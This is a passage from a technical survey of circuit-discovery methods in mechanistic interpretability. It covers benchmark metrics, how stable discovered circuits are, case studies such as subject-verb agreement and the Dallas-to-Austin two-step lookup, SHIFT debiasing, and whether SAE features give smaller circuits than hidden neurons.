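Scores from different papers are hard to compare because results depend so much on the method. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes the prompts, the patch inputs, the metric and the way of counting edges. Its four tasks cover indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset, which has an easy and a challenging part. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A private test set for the indirect-object task uses names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

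The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, it computes

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method finds components that help with the task, so higher scores are better, even above 1. Researchers who want to explain the model need the circuit-model distance (CMD), which measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the model's and is ideally 0.

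CPR and CMD can look contradictory. On indirect objects in Gemma 2, one method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores can't describe the same circuits, because if $f$ averages 3.20, its average distance from 1 is at least 2.20. The CPR presumably comes from edges selected for helpful effects, and the CMD from edges selected for strong effects of either sign.

The next table gives CMD for some of the methods. It includes attribution patching for both nodes and edges. The two integrated-gradients rows are both for edges. One method moves the input embeddings from clean to patch values, and the other moves the activations themselves, as Marks and colleagues do. A dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

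| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | ARC easy, Llama | ARC challenge, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
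| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |

Integrated gradients over the inputs did best on average across both metrics. Exact patching did much worse on Qwen than the estimates meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. Exact patching also measures each edge's effect with the rest of the model intact, so its scores don't account for interactions between edges.

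Node-level circuits score poorly partly because the benchmark counts each node kept as if all its outgoing edges were kept. The choice of replacement values also affected the scores. On the indirect object task in GPT-2, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used values from the patch inputs and 0.29 when it used averages. The benchmark's own tests always use patch inputs, so this result is stronger evidence for matching the search to the test than for using patch inputs in general.

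CMD also gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at 2% of the edges or fewer, and everything from 5% upwards, would have a CMD of only about 0.03. In GPT-2 small, 2% is about 650 edges, far more than a person could easily interpret. A method can therefore have a low CMD and still fail at the sizes that matter for finding a minimal circuit, so the faithfulness at each size is worth checking too.

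*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a learned mask. Their average reached a CPR of 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over the inputs, and had the lowest CMD, 0.04, on multiple choice in Qwen. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. Their method matched or beat the earlier ones on indirect objects in most models, with CMD between 0.01 and 0.04, but its CMD on multiple choice in Llama was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for edge attribution patching. No method led on every task, and the older gradient methods were often within a few hundredths of the best CMD.

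These circuits consist of heads and MLPs, so the ranking may not hold for SAE features. The benchmark tests SAEs only in a separate track on locating single concepts, where their features did no better than neurons.

### Whether repeated runs find the same circuit

Even if a circuit passes every test on one dataset, a search on another sample of the same prompts can find a different circuit. Researchers usually compare two circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 edges each that share 80 have an index of $80/120 \approx 0.67$.

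Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how edge effects vary between prompts in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. When they measured edges exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was about half its mean. With gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation of the average to about 5% of the mean for exact measurements and about 10% for gradient estimates. This is small for strong edges, but an edge whose average effect is close to the threshold can easily be included in the circuit found from one set of prompts and left out of the circuit found from another.

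Méloux and colleagues then repeated whole searches. When they resampled the prompts with replacement, pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 with new datasets of the same kind and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The paraphrasing average leaves out the subject-verb agreement task, so these results are weak evidence that circuits survive paraphrasing better than resampling. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have to share about 89 edges to reach 0.8.

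Some of this instability is among circuits that don't work. When Méloux and colleagues varied the search settings for the instruction-tuned Llama, the indirect-object circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model's prediction on at least 69% of prompts. Differences between failed circuits are less worrying. On a task where the model continues a date range with a later year, most circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts, but the overlap with a typical circuit still fell as low as 0.086. The date-range result is better evidence that quite different edge sets can perform equally well.

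In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven settings of the search and its evaluation together, using only options found in published code. Of 15,840 combinations for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, 7,561 returned a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Differences in size explain some of this low overlap. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and even when a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 200-edge one, the two share only 5% of their combined edges (a Jaccard index of 0.05).

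The circuits led to opposite descriptions of the model. About 48% placed most of the mechanism in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Two circuits of equal size disagreed about this 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits. The searches therefore found something real, but not enough to ensure that two analysts would reach the same conclusion. The choice of evaluation metric influenced the descriptions most, and the random choice of prompts had almost no effect. The study covers one task in one model.

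Some newer methods are designed to find stable circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* compares integrated gradients with an alternative, CEAP, on samples of 1,000 prompts in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped more across samples and were about equally faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the dataset, whereas Hadad and colleagues' proofs concern changes to a fixed circuit's inputs.

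In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) search for the circuit without patch inputs. They write several paraphrases of each prompt, compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over the paraphrases. In each layer, they then use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to retain the directions that account for 95% of the gradients' squared size. They rank a head or MLP matrix highly if the gradients in its part of the layer agree across prompts and it has a large share of the retained directions.

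On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings did about as well as attribution patching or better. For indirect objects in GPT-2, Wang and colleagues had already identified all ten of the highest-ranked heads. But the main test replaces the top-ranked units and measures how much worse the model performs. This shows that the model needs those units, but not that they are sufficient. The method ranks heads and weight matrices, so applying it to SAE features would first require deciding which weights belong to each feature.

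There is less evidence for SAE features. The ten nested masks in Gemma 9B differed only in how strongly training favoured small circuits, so they don't show whether new prompts or a new dictionary would lead to the same features. A stable circuit can also be wrong. Keeping only the features whose individual effects pass a threshold drops both features in a redundant pair, so this method can return the same wrong circuit in every run.

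### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness well above 1 | The circuit omits parts that lower the answer, or the model has almost no preference on some prompts | Measure the distance from 1; add nodes with negative effects; average the metric before dividing |
| The circuit works, and so does its complement | Redundant features outside the circuit | Search again with the circuit ablated |
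| Both scores are good, but removing a subset hurts the circuit more than the model | A missing backup for one step | Remove many random subsets, so that each feature is in several |
| Faithfulness is low although every node scored high | The search missed early nodes, or features that only work together | Patch some low-scoring nodes exactly; train a mask |
| The score collapses without error nodes | The dictionary doesn't represent what the task needs | Test the whole reconstruction for sufficiency and necessity |
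| The score falls on held-out prompts | Features for particular words | Use new words; report the early layers separately |
| The score falls on a new template | Overfitting, or a different mechanism | Search on the new template and compare the circuits |
| The average is near 1, but single prompts vary widely | Different prompts use different features | Plot every prompt; find the top feature for each |
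| The score changes with the replacement value | The values preserve different information, or one of them disrupts the model | State which information each value keeps; repeat with a second value |
| A random circuit does nearly as well | The circuit is very large, or the ablation removes too little | Compare at several sizes; check that ablating everything destroys performance |
| Repeated searches find different circuits | Scores near the threshold, redundancy, or circuits that don't work | Check faithfulness first; resample the prompts 100 times; report how often each feature appears |

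## What the circuits found look like

None of the circuits described here passes all of these tests. Researchers usually keep a circuit small enough to label by hand, which lowers its faithfulness. They then change the labelled features to see whether the output responds as the labels predict. Convincing interventions can therefore support a circuit even when its faithfulness score is poor.

### Subject-verb agreement

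Marks and colleagues examined sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", which Pythia-70M should continue with "have", and "The girl that the teacher sees", which needs "has". The circuit they found has 86 nodes, including some error nodes. Some of its features detect whether a noun is singular or plural, others detect the start or end of a relative clause or prepositional phrase, and others promote singular or plural verbs.

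Marks and colleagues found that these features form two pathways. In the first, embedding and MLP features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs in general. The second starts the same way but also uses the phrase-boundary features, which mark where the clause about the girls begins and ends. The information that "girls" is plural moves to "sees", the last word of the clause, where the verb features promote "have" even though the nearest noun, "teacher", is singular.

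The circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, as in "The secretaries near the cars", shares many of these features. Pythia-70M therefore handles two grammatical structures in much the same way. The overlap is smaller with the two templates in which no phrase separates the subject from its verb.

The circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21. If the full model's logit difference were 4 and ablating every node lowered it to 0, the circuit alone would give 0.84. The full model would then make the right verb 55 times as likely as the wrong one, while the circuit would make it only 2.3 times as likely. One missing link can break a chain in which every other node is right, so the two pathways may make up more than a fifth of the mechanism despite the low score.

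The evidence for necessity is better, since ablating a few nodes from the agreement circuits eliminated the full model's performance. The circuit probably contains important parts of the mechanism but is missing much of the rest. The division into two pathways is less certain because it depends on feature labels and estimated edges. Blocking the boundary features while leaving the noun features alone would test the second pathway more directly.

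In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit with the same faithfulness needed 223 nodes. It contains both pathways and another kind of feature, which Marks and colleagues call a noun phrase number tracker. This feature detects whether a phrase's head noun is singular or plural and stays active until the phrase ends. In the example, a plural tracker would be active from "girls" through "sees", promoting plural verbs at every position and most strongly at the last. Finding the two pathways in a second model makes it less likely that they are specific to Pythia-70M, although the same team labelled both circuits. Arora and colleagues have since built agreement circuits in Gemma 2 9B as part of a comparison with neurons.

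Marks and colleagues also automated the choice of task. They grouped Pythia-70M's next-token predictions in a large body of text into thousands of clusters and searched for a circuit for each. One cluster contains sequences like "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step 3 … Step", where the next token is "4". Its circuit combines two kinds of feature to produce the "4". Some are general succession features, which also work for letters and Roman numerals. Others are narrower features that recognise a repeated pattern, such as "A3 … A", and copy information from the "3".

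Another cluster, for "to" before a verb, also combines two mechanisms. One feature promotes "to" after words like "allowed", and another promotes it after the object of a verb, as in "would like Britain to". Prompts that look like one task to a researcher may therefore need two circuits. Marks and colleagues did not label most of these circuits and describe evaluating them as an open problem.

### Sentences with two readings

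Hanna and Mueller looked for circuits behind two kinds of ambiguous sentence opening, using 24 sentences of each kind. After "After the politician signed the bill", Pythia-70M favors a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed". After "The guitarist knew the song", it favors "was", which makes "the song" the subject of a new clause.

The circuits contain 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences. Most are active on a single word and lie in the embeddings or the first two layers. One feature active only on "the" affects the model's choice, though that word should favour neither reading. Features in later layers are more grammatical, including some for subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses, and they affect the output in the expected direction. On "bill", for example, object features promote the comma and subject features promote "was".

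Neither circuit's faithfulness is close to 1. It is 0.20 for the "knew" sentences and 3.48 for the "signed" sentences. Hanna and Mueller think the second circuit probably lacks many features that favour the comma. They also average each sentence's ratio instead of dividing the averages, so a few sentences on which the model is nearly undecided could have inflated the score. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than a thousand in Gemma 2 2B, too many to label by hand.

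The interventions are more convincing than the scores. On the "signed" sentences, Hanna and Mueller:

- set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at the final noun;
- set the clause-end features to 2.0 at the verb and to 0 at the final noun.

This reversed the model's preference from the comma to "was". A similar intervention on the "knew" sentences also reversed the preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The results held on a larger benchmark of about 15,900 sentences, even though the features came from only 48 sentences. The value of 2.0 is well above the features' average activations, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.41. The experiment therefore shows that these features can control the choice, but not how much they contribute at their usual strength.

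Hanna and Mueller also used the features to test whether the model represents one reading or both. On ambiguous sentences, more than half of the features for each reading were active. A classifier trained to recover grammatical structure from the activations also gave both readings moderate probability in every layer except the last. A model can have features for both readings active without detecting the ambiguity, and Hanna and Mueller leave open whether the models have any mechanism for detecting it.

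The circuits apply to a narrower behaviour than their labels suggest. After a complete sentence such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled", Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?". It answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other. The circuits for answering shared no features with those for reading in one sentence type and 0.2% in the other, which suggests that the model did not use its earlier grammatical analysis to answer. Changing the subject and object features also barely affected the answers. The most influential features for answering often promoted "Yes" and were active on phrases like "Of course".

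### Looking up a name in a Python dictionary

A good description of a mechanism should also predict where the model will fail. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* gives an example from its Python dictionary task. Given a dictionary such as `{"Emma": 18, "Ethan": 18}` and the request `age["Ethan"]`, the model should predict the first digit of the age as the next token, or "Traceback" if the name isn't a key.

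The circuit relies heavily on features that detect duplicate tokens. If the requested name has occurred before, the model outputs a digit, and otherwise it outputs an error. This works on ordinary dictionaries, but the features are active on any repeated token, not only on keys. The Gemma post therefore reverses the dictionary to map ages to names. Looking up "Ethan" now causes an error because "Ethan" is a value, but the name still occurs twice, so the features are still active.

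The model made the predicted mistake. With the normal dictionary, it gave the correct token, "1", a probability of 95%. With the reversed dictionary, it still gave "1" a probability of 66%, and gave the correct token, "Traceback", only 7.8%.

Every age in both dictionaries begins with 1, so the output doesn't show whether the model found Ethan's age or just produced a plausible digit. This weakens the example as evidence for the mechanism. A model that associates each name with the nearest number would make the same mistake without using duplicate-token features. Ablating those features on the reversed dictionary would help distinguish the two explanations. If the features cause the mistake, ablating them should raise the probability of "Traceback".

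The post also mentions a circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 features, but it doesn't name the task. The 95% figure may not apply to the dictionary circuit, whose task needed more features than the others.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have identified the state first and then its capital, or it could have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. To find out which, the researchers built an attribution graph using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, and grouped related features by hand.

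In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together promote "Austin". The model also has a shortcut to the answer, so the two-step route is only part of the explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting them to a negative multiple of their original activations. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the features for saying "Austin" but left the general capital features almost unchanged. The model then named a different state's capital. Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened the general capital features and left the Texas features almost unchanged. These selective effects support the graph better than a drop in the probability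 of "Austin" alone, which almost any damage to the model could cause.

The researchers then tested the middle step. They identified a group of California features using a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The later part of the computation therefore responds to whichever state is represented, even when the prompt still says "Dallas".

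Some swaps needed a stronger intervention, particularly when the inserted features did not represent a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into this circuit. A strong enough intervention may also produce an answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, so how well a swap supports the proposed circuit depends partly on the strength needed.

The researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions, which reduces the risk of fitting the explanation to the results. But they selected this prompt because the method worked on it. By their estimate, attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

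### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

The Dallas graph explains one prompt. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for circuits that work across many prompts in the 2-billion-parameter version of the first Gemma model. Each prompt gives examples of a simple task, as in "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", and the model has to infer the task and complete the last pair.

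Earlier research showed that averaging the residual stream at the arrows produces a *task vector*. Adding this vector to a prompt without examples makes the model do the task. Kharlapenko and colleagues wanted to know which features make up the vector. Running an SAE on it gave mostly irrelevant features, partly because an average of many activations is unlike the single activations an SAE is trained on. They therefore used gradient descent to adjust the feature weights, keeping the vector's effect on the task while penalising the total weight. This typically removed 50–80% of the active features.

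The remaining features included *task-execution features*. The one for antonyms is active on "and" in the ordinary phrase "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. In the example prompts, about 90% of these features' total activation falls on the arrows, where the model has to produce the next answer.

A circuit search then found *task-detection features*, which activate when an example has just completed the task. About 97% of their activation falls on answers such as "cold". The circuit connects the task-detection features to the execution features through attention outputs and MLP transcoders. This lets information that the earlier pairs are antonyms reach a later arrow, where the execution feature promotes another antonym.

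To test this connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated each task's strongest detection feature and measured the activation of the task's strongest execution feature. The activation fell substantially for most tasks, but the connection was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a present-tense verb into its "-ing" form. The researchers held the attention weights fixed, so the test would miss a detection feature that works by changing where a later arrow attends.

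They also checked whether the circuits were specific to their tasks. For each circuit, they ablated the most important nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the model on every other task. The ablations mostly harmed the original task, but they also harmed closely related ones, such as translation from different languages.

On average, a circuit of 500 nodes reached a faithfulness of 0.6 on new prompts, much better than 0.21. The circuit describes how detection leads to execution. Because the search covered only the last eight of the model's 18 layers, the circuit leaves out much of the earlier computation that determines that "cold" is the opposite of "hot".

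### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Some circuits represent a word before the model writes it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces how this happens in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Features for "accountant" are active on "is", and they activate other features that make "an" more likely.

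In the paper's tests, setting these planning features to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts it had answered wrongly made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random active features didn't help. Increasing the planning features while holding all other features fixed had a much weaker effect, so the "accountant" features promote "an" partly through the features in between.

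The interventions had almost no effect when the right article was "a". This makes sense because "a" is far more common, so a model can usually choose it without knowing the next noun. The smallest models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had planning features but often failed to activate enough of them.

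Lindsey and colleagues found that, before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" were often active and influenced how the line ended. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. The Qwen models' planning doesn't seem to extend as far, since they often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely used it to shape the words leading up to it.

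### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If researchers understand what the features in a circuit do, they should be able to predict how removing some of them will change the model's behavior on new data. Marks and colleagues tested this with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for removing a classifier's dependence on information it shouldn't use.

The training set contained only short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every answer right by using gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so the predictions of a classifier that uses only profession would match gender 50% of the time.

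Marks and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict profession from Pythia-70M's activations on biased biographies. They then searched for the circuit behind its predictions and found 67 features. After looking at example texts for each one, they judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote words associated with women. They set these 55 to zero and left the rest of the model intact. They could then retrain the classifier on the same biographies.

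The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Ablate random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
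| SHIFT, without retraining | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Concept-based classifier | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Ablate features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Ablate neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Train on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

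Because the four groups are equal in size, the profession and gender scores also show where the improvement came from. The original Pythia classifier was right on about 99% of male professors and female nurses, but on only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. With SHIFT, it was right on about 92.5% and 84.5%. The edit slightly lowered accuracy on biographies that matched the training data and raised it far more on the others.

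Ablating 55 random features changed almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. This is a weak control, though, because most of the random features were probably inactive on the biographies.

A better test of human judgement is to compare it with features chosen using balanced test labels. Marks and colleagues used these labels to find the 55 features that contributed most to gender-based predictions. For Pythia, the features they had chosen by judgement, without the labels, gave the same profession accuracy and did better on the worst group. For Gemma, their choices did slightly worse. Choosing neurons with the same labels did much worse in both models, because the neurons that mattered most for gender also carried information about profession.

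The concept-based classifier makes predictions from how closely an activation matches a set of concept vectors, without editing the model. It beat SHIFT on Gemma until Marks and colleagues retrained the edited classifier. They had removed 43 of the 46 features in Gemma's circuit, which nearly eliminated the dependence on gender but left one group at 50% accuracy. Retraining raised this to 92.9% without restoring the bias, even though gender still predicted every label in the training set.

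The Gemma results, from the version of the paper published in 2025, show that the method works on a second, larger model, but the same team tested it on the same biographies. The team had also built the dataset around gender, so they knew what kind of bias to look for. Someone searching for an unexpected bias might miss its features or remove useful ones. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that feature labels can vary between annotators.

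SHIFT provides good evidence that the ablated features mattered and that their labels were accurate enough to guide an edit. It does not test whether the circuit is sufficient. It also does not test whether the edges are right, because the edit would have had the same result even if Marks and colleagues had gotten every connection between the 55 features wrong.

### What the circuits share and what they leave out

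In most of these circuits, features in early layers detect particular words, later ones represent something more general, such as "plural subject" or "Texas", and features near the output promote particular tokens. The circuits also tend to contain several routes to the same answer. The subject-verb agreement circuit has two pathways, the circuit for the Dallas prompt has a shortcut, and Kharlapenko and colleagues often found several competing detection and execution features for one task. A search for the smallest sufficient set of features might keep only one of these routes.

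The scored circuits also omit similar parts of the computation.

| Task | Model | Size | Faithfulness | Early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a relative clause | Pythia-70M | 86 nodes | 0.21 | Score starts at layer 2 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | Gemma 2 2B | 223 nodes | 0.21 | Score ignores the first third of the circuit |
| "signed the bill" | Pythia-70M | 65 features | 3.48 | Embeddings and layer 0 left intact |
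| "knew the song" | Pythia-70M | 155 features | 0.20 | Embeddings and layer 0 left intact |
| Learning from examples | Gemma 2B | 500 nodes | 0.6 on average | Search omits the first ten layers |

There are good reasons to treat the early layers separately, but none of these scores shows that the circuit can perform the whole task starting from the input words. Scoring every circuit by the same rule would make their sizes easier to compare.

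Other gaps depend on the method. Marks and colleagues can't interpret the error nodes in their agreement circuits, so they infer the nodes' roles from their positions. Hanna and Mueller set aside some features that seem to be active at random or on almost all text, although these affect the output. They also haven't tested what their edges mean, so when two features feed into a third, both might be necessary or either might be enough. The Dallas graph, like those of Ameisen and colleagues, doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words.

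A circuit can also leave out the step a researcher most wants to understand. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces why a model trained to reason step by step wrote "Wait" after proposing the answer 70. The main contributors were features that promote words used to reconsider an answer. Most of their remaining input came directly from token embeddings, with no meaningful contribution from the "70", so the graph doesn't show what made the model reconsider its answer.

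## Whether features give smaller circuits than neurons

Neurons would be the simplest units for a circuit, since they need no trained dictionary and leave no reconstruction error. One of the main arguments for SAE features is that a circuit for the same behaviour needs far fewer of them, but recent experiments suggest that this depends on which neurons the features are compared with.

### The case for features

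Marks and colleagues searched for subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, once with features and error nodes and once with neurons. On held-out prompts, fewer than 100 feature-circuit nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. Completeness showed a similar gap, since ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance, but it took hundreds of neurons to have the same effect.

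The figure of 100 nodes does not hold equally well for every sentence template. The 86-node circuit for agreement across a relative clause had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the easier templates must account for much of the good result. The figure also covers only the first part of the curve. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes the same team's feature circuits as needing thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges to explain a behaviour. Both descriptions can be right, because recovering the last part of the performance usually takes many more nodes than recovering the first, as it did in Hanna and Mueller's circuits.

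Error nodes make the count harder to interpret. A circuit with 80 features and 10 error nodes would count as 90 nodes, but each error node holds 512 numbers, so the 10 together hold 5,120, more than three times as many as 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes and neurons can't be compared fairly. They also plot the curves without error nodes, but removing those in the residual stream disrupts the model, so these curves don't settle the question either. This problem affects the completeness result less, because that result doesn't depend on ablating error nodes.

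The definition of "neuron" complicates this comparison even more. Marks and colleagues use the word for any coordinate of the vectors they study, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, all of which lie after the output projection. Their candidates did not include the hidden neurons inside the MLP, where the nonlinearity acts.

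### Why the choice of coordinates matters

The nonlinearity gives an MLP's hidden layer special axes, which the MLP's output lacks. If two hidden neurons receive the inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Rotating the hidden layer therefore changes what the network computes, whereas rotating the residual stream need not.

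The output projection also spreads each hidden neuron over many coordinates. If neuron $i$ has activation $h_i$ and output weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, it adds $h_i \mathbf{w}_i$ to the residual stream. To a first approximation, its effect on the metric is

$$h_i\,(\mathbf{g} \cdot \mathbf{w}_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} h_i\, g_j\, w_{ij},$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the MLP output and $d$ is the number of output coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, $d$ is 4,096. If every term in the sum were equal, a circuit of output coordinates would need 3,687 of them to keep 90% of an effect that comes from one hidden neuron. Real weights are less even, and many hidden neurons write to the same coordinates, so the actual saving is smaller.

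An SAE on the MLP output can undo this spreading, because one of its features can point along $\mathbf{w}_i$. Features should therefore give smaller circuits than output coordinates even if they only recover the hidden neurons. We can conclude that a dictionary adds something only if its circuits are also smaller than those made of hidden neurons.

### Hidden neurons against SAE features

Arora and colleagues made this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B in a 2026 ICML paper. They used the same four agreement templates, with 300 prompt pairs per template for the search and 40 others for the test. They took the features from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, using dictionaries eight times as wide as the activation vectors. For each kind of unit, they ranked the nodes by estimated effect, kept the top $k$, set the rest to their averages and plotted faithfulness and completeness against $k$.

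When nodes were ranked with integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. This removed most of the SAE features' advantage, though their circuits were still somewhat smaller. Ranking the nodes with RelP instead closed the remaining gap for MLPs. About 200 hidden neurons, out of 458,752 at every token position, then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

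If anything, the scoring rules favoured the features. Arora and colleagues counted each error node in an SAE circuit as one node, even though it holds 4,096 numbers in this model. The hidden neurons matched the features without any such allowance.

The distribution of scores helps explain the result. Arora and colleagues found that integrated-gradients scores were more spread out for hidden neurons than for the other coordinates, with more extreme values. A search that keeps the highest-scoring nodes therefore needs fewer of them to reach the same total effect. The top hidden neurons also came from all depths of the model, whereas the top MLP output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

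Two further experiments make it less likely that the result depends on one setup. In Gemma 2 2B, hidden neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than those from MLP output coordinates and close in size to those from SAE features, whether the SAE dictionary had 16,000 or 65,000 features. Hidden neurons were also competitive in Gemma 2 9B. The other experiment searched with single prompts instead of pairs and estimated each node's effect relative to zero. Hidden neurons gave considerably smaller circuits than the other representations, whether the test replaced ablated nodes with averages or zeros.

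However, all these size comparisons use subject-verb agreement, which neurons may represent unusually well. Grammatical number is common in text, so training may favor dedicating neurons to it. A rare name or phrase might be harder to find in individual neurons.

The figure of 200 also covers only the MLPs. The attention heads keep running during a test of hidden neurons, and whatever they can do with every hidden neuron ablated counts as part of the baseline. Marks and colleagues' circuits include attention outputs and the residual stream, so their 100 nodes are not directly comparable to these 200. Neither of those two sites has an element-wise nonlinearity to single out useful axes. Arora and colleagues give no equally compact set of coordinates for them, so the argument for features remains stronger there. They also did not test a dictionary trained on the hidden layer itself, which might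 need fewer nodes than either the hidden neurons or the SAEs on the MLP output.

A circuit with few nodes can still have a very large number of connections. Arora and colleagues ranked the edges between the 1,000 highest-scoring hidden neurons, and their best method needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. That is too many for anyone to follow in a diagram, even though a list of 200 neurons may be short enough to read.

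### Naming the neurons in a circuit

The practical value of a small circuit depends on whether a person can label its parts. Arora and colleagues tried labeling them for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had traced with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and 50 similar questions. For each question, they kept every hidden neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the summed logits of the five most likely answers, except for 12 neurons active on almost everything.

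For Dallas, this left 257 neurons. The researchers then chose 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups in the transcoder graph. Rescaling one group's activations at a time changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

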